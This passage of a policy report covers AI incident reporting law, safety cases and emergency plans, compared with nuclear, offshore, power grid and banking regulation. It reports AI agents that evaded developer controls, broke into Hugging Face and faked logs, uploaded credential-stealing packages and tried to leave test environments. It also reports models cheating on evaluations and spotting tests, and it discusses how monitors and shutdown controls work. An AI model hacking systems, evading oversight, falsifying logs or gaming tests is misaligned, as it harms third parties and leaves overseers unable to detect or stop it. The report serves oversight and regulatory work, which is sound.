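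The hardest condition to satisfy is that the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute's definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the agents did both. But it also requires a foreseeable path to mass casualties or a billion dollars in losses. Arnold and Llerena thought that a break-in with limited monetary harm and no injuries fell far short of that requirement.

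California officials took the same view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Snow was speaking before OpenAI published its full report, so officials may not have considered the evidence about the faked logs. Even with that evidence, a developer could make a reasonable case for not reporting. The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

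The law also may not have covered the main model. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, notes that public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for mandatory reporting. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

### Whether the EU required a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act, read literally, might not have required the report.

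The argument starts with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt when they added rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Nobody died, Hugging Face doesn't count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public record contains no sign of a sufficiently grave rights violation. Property seems to mean physical objects here, and the agents broke into servers without physically damaging them.

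The Commission's guidelines address this by also counting "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Their examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, in which a person or the model itself copies the weights out of a secure environment. The Institute points out that the word "self" only makes sense if the model can be the attacker. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires signatories to report when their model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach.

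The Institute finds this reading compelling, because a definition that left out most cyberattacks would defeat the purpose of reporting dangerous models to regulators. The Commission alone also enforces these rules, so companies have good reason to follow its interpretation. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and neither the guidelines nor the code settles how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

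Another difficulty is that the Act applies only to models on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on July 9, two days before the break-in. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, because a report that omitted the internal model would hardly contain the "relevant information" the Act requires. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the incident.

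Regulators may already have missed information because of this uncertainty. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported the breach of the Australian health portal.

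### What California's definition would catch

The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that California replace most of the judgements in its definition of a reportable incident with events that a developer can observe. A model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or unauthorised access to unreleased weights would each be reportable when it happened, even if no one was harmed. The table applies the current and proposed rules to several cases, including the one in which OpenAI's agents took over a German message board.

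| Event | Reportable in California now? | Reportable under the proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | No, according to Cal OES | Yes |
| Agents take over the German message board | No | Probably, if they got around the developer's controls |
| A foreign state steals unreleased weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes |
| The hospital break-in, with two patients injured | Yes | Yes |
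| The hospital break-in, when the pharmacist intervenes | Probably not | Yes |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a control stops it | No | Only as a near miss |

Officials would hear about most currently reportable events from a hospital, the police or the news, though they could still learn from a report which company's model was responsible, which isn't always obvious. But the legislature also wanted timely reporting to help government respond to emerging risks to public safety, according to the findings in AGORA's copy of the statute. The current definition is poorly suited to this because it mostly covers events only after someone has been injured.

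California's whistleblower protections define critical safety incidents more broadly. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the theft of a model's weights counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, even if the model doesn't exceed the computing threshold. An employee who works on these risks could therefore be dealing with an incident that meets the labour code's definition but that the company has no duty to report to Cal OES. Using the broader definition for reporting too would be an easy improvement, though it would still leave out most escapes.

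In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) called for recommendations on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition. The November recommendations include expanded incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Any expansion should probably cover more than frontier models, because the Institute expects models trained with less than 10^26 operations to overtake today's best ones soon.

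### How a report tests the plan

A short reporting deadline gets information to officials sooner and helps them see how long a company took to notice an incident. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, nine days after it happened. If California's law had covered the break-in, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, 24 days after the break-in. An official who received the report that day could have worked out that the company took between nine and 24 days to discover the incident. New York's 72-hour rule would have required the report by July 23, narrowing the range to between nine and 12 days.

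The states' four items reveal much less about what happened inside the company. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June, but a form that asks for the date of the incident and a short description wouldn't necessarily bring this out. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that officials would want answered, including how the company detected the breach, how long it then took to limit the damage, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it told those affected. A report could cover most of this with a few times, each testing a different part of the plan:

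- from the start of the incident to the first alert, which tests monitoring;
- from the first alert to the moment someone with authority to stop the model heard about it, which tests escalation;
- from that moment to the end of the harmful activity, which tests containment;
- from identifying the victims to warning them, which tests notification.

In the hypothetical hospital case, companies with good and bad plans could both file an accurate report by the deadline. The times would tell them apart and give each company something specific to improve in its next exercise.

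A company in the middle of an emergency may not know all of this within 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident. California allows a similar approach, but the second report is optional, and a company has less reason to write it if its timeline is embarrassing.

### Near misses, and the risk of too many reports

A near miss can expose a weakness in the plan while there is still time to fix it. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to require reports of near misses and of any other incident that the developer thinks bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. It is unclear whether the EU's reporting duty covers near misses. The Institute argues that it should when a near miss indicates a material increase in the systemic risk from a model.

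The usefulness of a reporting duty depends on which events count as incidents. If a developer's agents tried a forbidden network connection 200 times a day and a firewall blocked every attempt, a duty to report each one would produce 73,000 reports a year, nearly all of them useless. Even the Institute's more objective categories could produce too many reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tests, and one model turned in a screenshot of a fake web app instead of doing its task. If every such trick counted as getting around the developer's controls, the serious cases would be hard to find.

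Cal OES seems wary of this. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. But the present definition excludes far more than that aim requires. Arnold and Llerena propose leaving less urgent events to periodic reports, which could be anonymised and aggregated. A reasonable division would be to report individually any case in which an agent got past a control and reached a system it wasn't supposed to, and to report blocked attempts as a quarterly count, with a phone call if the count rises suddenly.

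### The incentive not to look

If the duty to report an incident begins only when a company discovers it, the company has a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its April break-in only because it reviewed old tests in July. A developer that never did such a review would have had no duty to report the break-in.

The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois reduces this problem because a company can't wait for certainty, but somebody still has to look at the logs before forming a belief. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends pairing a broader definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Of the proposed amendments, this one would do the most to connect reporting with the emergency plan, because failing to monitor would itself be a breach.

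The same incentive affects the summaries that large developers send Cal OES about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. They cover whatever assessments the developer has carried out, so a developer that assesses less has less to disclose. The Institute would replace the summaries with quarterly risk reports on topics set by law.

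Lawmakers could also reward companies that report, because a company that expects only trouble from reporting will interpret every definition as narrowly as it can. Aviation has a safe harbour that protects people from sanctions if they report certain events, and the Institute suggests that the EU consider something similar. Under a milder version, the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The protection would need limits so that a developer couldn't excuse months of ignored warnings by reporting them.

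### What the agency can do with a report

Cal OES must review developers' reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack under other powers. The Institute wants Cal OES to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with help from outside experts, and publish its findings.

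Expertise is another constraint. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources or knowledge to deal with incidents that affect national security, and they worry about reports sitting in an agency with little authority to act. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, now works at Cal OES. Sorting may be a small team's main task, since one report of an agent still at large matters more than a hundred about agents already stopped.

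Cal OES also can't pass a report to other developers whose models might fail in the same way, which could be a serious weakness. If OpenAI had filed a confidential report with Cal OES in July and said nothing in public, Anthropic might never have searched its own old tests. The Institute recommends letting the agency send confidential alerts to companies exposed to the same vulnerability.

California has not yet published figures on filings since the duty began. Its first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no summary as filed. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible for privacy, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A summary with no incidents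 wouldn't show whether companies were complying, because it could mean that nothing met the definition, that companies had failed to report, or that they hadn't looked.

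## Safety cases and emergency plans compared

Officials can't tell from a year without incident reports whether a developer's models are safe. Regulators of some hazardous industries instead require the operator to submit a safety case, which argues that its installation is safe.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. On an oil platform, one claim might be that a fire in the gas compression module can't reach the control room. The evidence might be a laboratory test in which the wall between them withstood flames for two hours. The argument would be that the gas in the module would burn out before then. Engineers start with the broad claim that the platform is acceptably safe and divide it until each part is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or a maintenance record to support.

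Reviewers often find more to question in a safety case's arguments than in its evidence. For example, the laboratory may have tested the wall correctly in a furnace, but leaking gas can explode before it burns, and the furnace test doesn't show whether the wall would survive a blast.

An emergency plan starts from the assumption that the safety case's broad claim has turned out to be false. It doesn't need to estimate how likely a fire is, but it must set out who would raise the alarm, how people would get out and who would shut off the gas. This makes a plan easier to test, because a crew can rehearse an evacuation. A safety case may depend on an explosion happening less than once in 10,000 years, which nobody can check by watching one platform.

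### Piper Alpha and the offshore rules

Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, had walls designed to resist fire but not explosions. On July 6, 1988, the night shift started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Escaping gas exploded, and the blast broke through the walls and disabled the control room. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block and waited for helicopters, which could not land because of the smoke. Nobody gave a general order to leave. The managers of two connected platforms hesitated to shut down, and the oil they kept producing fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 men.

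In 1990, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended a safety case for every offshore installation. Each case would need to demonstrate that the crew would have a temporary refuge that could protect them for a stated time while they organised an evacuation. The operator would therefore have to argue that an explosion was unlikely and also show that people could survive one.

Under the current offshore regulations, which date from 2015, a company can't operate an installation in British waters until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The company must then follow the case and review it at least every five years. Separate regulations from 1995 require an emergency response plan, which the company must practise as often as appropriate.

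### Seveso III and COMAH

Chemical sites on land have a parallel regime under the EU's Seveso III directive of 2012, named after the Italian town where a chemical plant released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. Britain adopted most of the directive through *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH. They require operators to do whatever is needed to prevent major accidents and reduce the harm from any that occur, and to show the regulator that they have done so.

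An operator's further duties depend on how much of a dangerous substance it has on site. Above a lower threshold, it needs a written accident prevention policy. Above a higher one, it must also submit a safety report, the chemical industry's version of a safety case, and keep an emergency plan. Revenue doesn't affect these duties, so a small company has the same ones as a multinational that stores the same amount of chlorine. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer of the most dangerous model in California could be exempt from having a plan because its revenue is too low.

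| Document | Who prepares it | Longest time between reviews | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report | Operator | Five years | None, but the regulator examines the report |
| Internal emergency plan | Operator | Three years | At least every three years |
| External emergency plan, for the surrounding area | Local authority | Three years | At least every three years, with the emergency services |

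Regulation 12 of the COMAH regulations sets the three-year limit for internal plans. SLR Consulting's *COMAH safety reports* (2024) stresses that the five-year duty is to review the safety report, which needn't mean submitting a new one. The external plan depends on people who don't work for the operator, and *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that the 2015 regulations introduced a duty for responders to cooperate in testing it.

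The safety report must demonstrate, among other things, that the operator has drawn up an internal emergency plan. The COMAH regulations also list items the plan must contain, all of which a framework under SB 53 could leave out. The plan must give the name or position of the person authorised to start emergency procedures and of the person who will coordinate the response on site. It must describe the foreseeable events that could lead to a major accident, how staff will respond and what equipment they will use. It must also cover warnings, staff training and contact with the local authority.

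The operator must put its plan into effect without delay when a major accident happens, or when an uncontrolled event could reasonably be expected to lead to one. A similar rule for AI might have applied in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet but had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

COMAH's regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, or the Office for Nuclear Regulation at nuclear sites, acting jointly with the relevant environment agency. Operators must help the regulator carry out inspections and gather information. If an operator's measures for preventing or limiting accidents are seriously deficient, the regulator must prohibit the site, or the part concerned, from operating. No American state agency has a comparable duty when an AI developer's emergency plan is poor.

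The three-year interval would be too long for AI. A storage tank changes little in that time, but a frontier developer can release several models in a year and reorganise the teams that would have to shut them down. An AI law could instead require a test after any change that affects how staff would shut a model down, and at fixed intervals even if nothing has changed.

A safety case and an emergency plan can both miss the same accident. In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, and the vapour exploded. Industry and regulators had not considered so large an explosion credible at a depot of this kind, so the emergency plans did not cover one. If a company takes its list of possible emergencies from its safety case, its plan will omit the same accidents. An AI developer's emergency plan should therefore cover some failures that are ruled out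 in its safety case, such as a monitor that stops working without anyone noticing.

### The Nimrod Review

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a bay that the crew couldn't reach and had no extinguishing system. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the consultancy QinetiQ had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

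In the Nimrod Review (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry. Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the analysis as paperwork and missed what he considered the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

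Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general. Many were too long, and companies often had consultants write them with little help from the people who operated the equipment. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house, that those people could understand and use. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety.

Most of this also applies to emergency plans. A consultant can write one without speaking to the engineers on call, and a long plan is of little use to someone who has ten minutes to act. A plan can also have the equivalent of an open hazard, such as a promise to write a procedure later. The remedy for both is to make someone responsible for each unfinished item and to ensure management knows how many there are.

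The problem of working towards a desired conclusion applies less directly to emergency plans. The Nimrod's safety case had to conclude that the aircraft was safe, whereas an emergency plan does not have to prove anything, and an unannounced drill can show in an evening that a plan has no substance. A company can lose this advantage if it cites the plan to persuade a regulator that its models are safe, because a failed drill then threatens the approval and gives managers a reason to arrange drills that succeed.

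### Safety cases for AI in 2026

No AI law in force requires a safety case by that name. The EU code of practice comes closest. When a signatory places a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, what safety margins it has allowed and what would invalidate its reasoning. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but not to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's September proposal would add a duty to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs.

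Anthropic has voluntarily published several arguments of this kind. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run for obligations that the company's own scaling policy might later impose. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own actions. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

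Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section is recognisably a safety case, with eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to take harmful actions while evading detection. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, which draw on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. The section also lists reasons the argument might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

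The emergency plan matters most to claim 5, that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is "likely to be mitigated". Some of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning it examines a model's actions after they happen. An alert from such a monitor limits the harm only if somebody responds in time. Testing claim 5 therefore requires knowing how quickly Anthropic's staff can act, as well as how much its monitors catch.

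In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

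Reviewers can thus accept a safety case's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument, but it matters which reasons they accept. If the risk is low because a model can't yet do much damage, the case weakens with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay just as good. The developer would need to know which new ability would invalidate the case and have an emergency plan ready before a model acquires it.

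Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's findings were similarly mixed on the risk that AI systems, by automating research, speed up AI development too quickly for people to manage. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

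The August report also disclosed a gap in a safeguard that Anthropic thought it had in place, the classifiers meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Tests of how well the classifiers worked could not have revealed this. A safety case therefore needs evidence that each safeguard is running everywhere the case relies on it.

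In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders can yet verify much in this area. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's report has more structure than this suggests, but several of its claims use terms such as "somewhat likely", which would be hard to refute with a few months of observations. Good behaviour in the underlying tests may also be poor evidence of how a model will behave later, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported.

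The law also does not oblige Anthropic to keep producing these reports in their present form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company has written a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its scaling policy and has no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

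These difficulties are a reason to require tested emergency plans before the science of AI safety cases matures. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model lacks hidden aims, but anyone allowed to watch can time how long a company takes to cut off a model's access.

### A worked example: revoking access within one hour

Suppose a developer's safety case for a business agent contains the claim that "access can be revoked within one hour". This supports the broader claim that staff can stop a malfunctioning agent before it does serious damage. The developer expects the emergency plan to make the one-hour claim true.

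The wording first needs to specify when the hour starts, which could be when the harm begins, when the first alert arrives or when someone gives the order. In the invented incident with the deleted records, deletions on the developer's own service stopped 40 minutes after the alert, so the claim held there if the hour started with the alert. It failed for both cloud providers, which took 70 minutes and two hours, and for the customer running its own copy, who took 95 minutes. An honest version of the claim would be: "Within one hour of the first alert, no agent on our service or our cloud providers' services can take further action." The safety case would have to deal separately with customers' own copies, which this version leaves out.

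The developer can then divide the hour between the steps in its plan and collect evidence for each one.

| Narrower claim | Minutes allowed | Evidence needed | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer recognises that the alert is serious | 15 | Response times for real alerts, including nights and weekends | Frequent false alarms may have taught staff to wait |
| Someone with authority answers the call | 15 | Unannounced calls to the incident lead and deputies; the current rota | All of them may be at the same company event |
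| That person orders the suspension | 10 | Signed authority to act; decisions in past incidents and drills | Drills don't cost the company any sales |
| Engineers revoke the agents' access | 5 | Logs of the control working on live systems; a list of who can use it | An agent may hold credentials that nobody recorded |
| Both cloud providers do the same | 15 | Contracts, and timed test requests to each provider | A provider may not believe the request is genuine |

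One incident suggests that the steps after detection deserve the most attention. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A claim that the developer could stop a run within one hour would have failed despite the fast detection. OpenAI has since built faster shutdown controls, which would shorten the fourth step in the table but not the time spent deciding whether to use them.

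The developer also needs enough tests. If it runs *n* full drills under realistic conditions and meets the one-hour limit every time, the highest failure rate consistent with those results, at the usual 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is 78% after two successful drills and 26% after ten. The developer would need 59 successes in a row to show that the plan fails less than 5% of the time.

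No company will hold 59 full drills a year, but a company can test the steps separately. It could call the incident lead without warning every week and revoke a test account's access every day, then use a few full drills to check that each step leads smoothly to the next. The results count only if the drills resemble real emergencies, so fifty successes on weekday mornings would be weak evidence that the company could respond on a Saturday night.

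The one-hour claim also depends on an alert arriving. OpenAI's monitor gave no warning of the Hugging Face break-in because the company wasn't running it on those tests. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about detection, with evidence that the monitor covers every place where the agent runs. If the developer also relies on that monitor to show that its agents rarely misbehave, a single fault in it could undermine both the claim that an emergency is unlikely and the claim that staff would stop one quickly.

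If a drill shows that revoking an agent's access takes two hours, longer than the safety case claims, the developer has to restrict the agent as well as correct the claim. Suppose the safety case treats the loss of 1,000 records after an alert as tolerable, and the agent can delete 1,000 an hour. With a two-hour response, the developer would have to limit the agent to 500 deletions an hour until a later drill met the original time.

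## Emergency planning rules for nuclear plants, power grids, oil drilling and banks

American nuclear regulators can treat a reactor much as that developer treats its agent. Before a new reactor starts up under a combined construction and operating licence, its owner must hold a full emergency exercise with state and local governments. If the exercise exposes deficiencies outside the plant, the owner may run the reactor at no more than 5% of its rated power until the local authorities correct them. Other industries rarely tie permission to operate so closely to a drill.

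| Who must plan | What the plan covers | Who approves it | How often the company tests it | Who watches | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Staffing, grading emergencies, warning and protecting the public, recovery | Federal nuclear regulator | Every two years | Two federal agencies | Correction, a repeat exercise if necessary, possible shutdown |
| US power grid companies | Identifying, grading, handling and reporting cyber incidents | Nobody outside the company | Every 15 months, and a discussion is enough | Nobody, though auditors later read the records | Lessons and updates within 90 days |
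| US offshore oil companies | Spill scenarios, equipment, response team, contacts | Federal offshore regulator | Team discussion every year, whole plan over three years | The regulator may attend, or call a surprise drill | The regulator can demand changes |
| EU financial firms | Containing computer failures and attacks, restoring services, communication | The firm's own board | Every year, plus a simulated attack every three years at selected firms | Internal auditors; a public authority for the simulated attack | A plan for repairs, and possible penalties |
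| Largest US banks | Going bankrupt without a public rescue | Two federal regulators review it | No fixed schedule of live tests | The same regulators | A deadline, then limits on the bank's business |

### Nuclear plants

The American rules date from the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when residents received contradictory advice about whether to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrote its requirements the following year. The NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980) gives the aim as assuring that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken". A plan can therefore fail because equipment or staff are lacking, or because no one would use them.

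The same wording still applies to licences. According to *Emergency plans*, a section of the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), the NRC can't issue a reactor's first operating licence without finding reasonable assurance on both points. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) first reviews state and local plans. The NRC then reviews the owner's plan and makes the overall finding.

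A nuclear plant's emergency plan has to meet 16 standards. Several deal with problems that AI developers also have. The plant's owner must keep enough staff on every shift to begin a response, grade emergencies using a scheme based partly on instrument readings, and decide in advance what the first messages to officials and the public will contain. Other standards depend on geography, with planners preparing to evacuate or shelter people within about 10 miles of the plant and to protect food supplies within about 50 miles.

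Appendix E to the regulations, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, gives operators 15 minutes to declare an emergency once readings cross a set level, and another 15 to notify state and local governments. Operators may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the plant and avoiding a declaration. If a similar rule had required OpenAI to declare an emergency when an agent reached the internet from a closed test, the team that noticed this in late May 2026 would have had half an hour to make the declaration and notify the authorities.

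A licensed senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running. In an emergency, the crew may depart from the conditions of the plant's licence if this is immediately necessary to protect the public. The regulations, as published by eCFR, require a senior operator's approval but not an executive's, so someone who can make this expensive decision is already on site.

Each plant tests its own plan every two years and takes part in exercises with the surrounding governments. The owner must vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle and include an armed attack, a rapid escalation and an event with little or no release of radiation. The last can show whether staff would order an unnecessary evacuation, which is also dangerous. The NRC receives each scenario at least 60 days ahead, but the participants shouldn't be able to anticipate it. Owners must also test communication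 lines with neighbouring governments every month.

FEMA evaluates the state and local response, and the NRC evaluates the plant's. NRC headquarters and regional staff also typically take part in four full-scale exercises a year, according to the agency's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*. This lets the regulator practice its own role in the response, which no AI law yet requires.

The owner must correct every weakness that an exercise reveals. If the exercise didn't test the plan well enough, the NRC can require another. Under its own rule, on CustomsMobile, FEMA expects a state to show that it has corrected its weaknesses, by repeating the exercise if necessary. If the NRC finds that overall preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance, the owner has four months to fix the problems before the NRC decides whether to shut the plant. CustomsMobile's *Memorandum of Understanding Between NRC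 and FEMA* also links FEMA's withdrawal of its approval to enforcement by the NRC, so a county's failure can have consequences for the plant.

The NRC's rule on revising an emergency plan is far stricter than California's. A plant's owner needs the NRC's permission for any change that would reduce the plant's ability to respond to an emergency. The owner can make other changes without permission, but has to analyse them first and report them within 30 days. California only requires developers to publish and justify material changes, including those that weaken the plan.

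One weakness of this system is that a reactor can run for four months with an inadequate plan, or longer if the commission considers the deficiencies insignificant or the interim measures adequate. Another is that plants no longer have to hold exercises every year. In December 1992 a Virginia utility petitioned the NRC to require them every two years instead, and the commission changed the rule in 1996.

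The NRC may loosen its emergency planning rules further. In July 2026 it proposed letting every type of reactor use performance-based planning, which is already available to small modular reactors and some others. Under this approach, the owner doesn't have to meet the 16 standards but must show through drills and other measures that it can carry out the necessary functions. Power Magazine described the proposal as a bundle of 17 measures under a presidential order to overhaul the commission's rules. The order's deadline was November 23, and officials said in March that they were on target to meet it (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). Performance-based planning might suit AI better than a fixed list, since nobody knows which procedures will still make sense in two years. But it depends on inspectors who can tell whether a drill shows that a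 developer can respond to an emergency or was staged to look good.

### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the companies that run the continent's high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. One standard, CIP-008, requires these companies to have a written plan for responding to cyber incidents at the more important installations, though no official has to approve the plan. It must explain how the company identifies and grades incidents, who does what, and how staff handle each incident.

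Companies must test the plan at least once every 15 calendar months. According to Texas RE, the body that oversees the standards in most of Texas, they can do this by responding to a real incident, running an operational exercise, or holding a paper drill or tabletop discussion. A company that chooses a tabletop discussion every time could comply for years without checking whether anyone can disconnect a compromised machine.

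CIP-008 is much stricter about keeping the plan up to date than SB 53, which requires an annual review. After a test or a real reportable incident, the company has 90 days to record what it learned, revise the plan and tell everyone with a role in it. If someone's role changes, or a change in technology affects the plan, the company has 60 days to revise the plan and tell them.

NERC also had a reporting duty that covered almost no incidents, a problem California now faces. Grid companies reported no cyber incidents under the older standard for 2015 and 2016, because an event counted only if it had compromised or disrupted a reliability function. In 2016, a federal response team handled 59 incidents in the energy sector, although that figure includes oil and gas. In 2018, FERC ordered NERC to widen the duty, and the version in force since 2021 also covers attempts.

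To avoid an excessive number of reports, each company defines for itself what counts as an attempt to compromise its systems. ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020), a guide from another regional overseer, gives the deadlines as one hour for a reportable incident and the next calendar day for an attempt, with updates within seven days. These deadlines start to run only when the company has determined the type of event, so a slow investigation can still delay the report. Companies have also found the definition difficult to write. ReliabilityFirst's *Finding and fixing trouble spots in your Incident Response Program* (2022) describes "multiple issues" with companies' incident response in the preceding months and advises them to give the response team well-defined criteria.

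The present version of the incident standard should apply until at least 2028. FERC approved 11 revised cyber standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and they take effect on April 1, 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC has also written the next version of the incident standard, *CIP-008-7*.

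### Financial firms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers computer failures and cyberattacks. Firms must have plans they can activate without delay, with containment measures suited to each type of incident and procedures for restoring services and informing staff, customers and authorities. A firm's board approves these arrangements and remains responsible for them. Small firms follow a lighter version of the rules.

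Most firms must test these plans every year, and again after a substantive change to the systems that support their critical functions. The test scenarios must include a cyberattack and a switch to backup systems. Independent internal auditors review the plans.

Authorities also select the more important firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. Specialists study how real attackers would target the firm and then attack its live systems, usually for at least 12 weeks. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, and it can halt the test because a mistake could harm a bank's customers. The defenders treat what they find as real, so the test can show how long they take to notice an intruder and whom they call. Afterwards the firm writes a repair plan, and the authority confirms that the test met the requirements.

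A firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after first becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one normally a month after that. This resembles the two-stage reporting that Arnold and Llerena proposed for AI, except that here the later reports are compulsory.

DORA can affect AI developers indirectly. If a bank uses an outside technology service for a critical function, the contract must require the supplier to maintain and test contingency plans and to cooperate in the bank's penetration tests. A hosted AI model would normally count as such a service. A developer that serves a European bank may therefore already owe that bank a tested plan, even if no government has asked for one. But the contract would protect the bank's operations, and might not protect a third party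 whose servers the model attacked.

### CIRCIA

The United States has no reporting duty like DORA's that applies across its critical industries. Congress tried to create one in March 2022 with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The act left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and companies don't have to report until CISA's rule takes effect.

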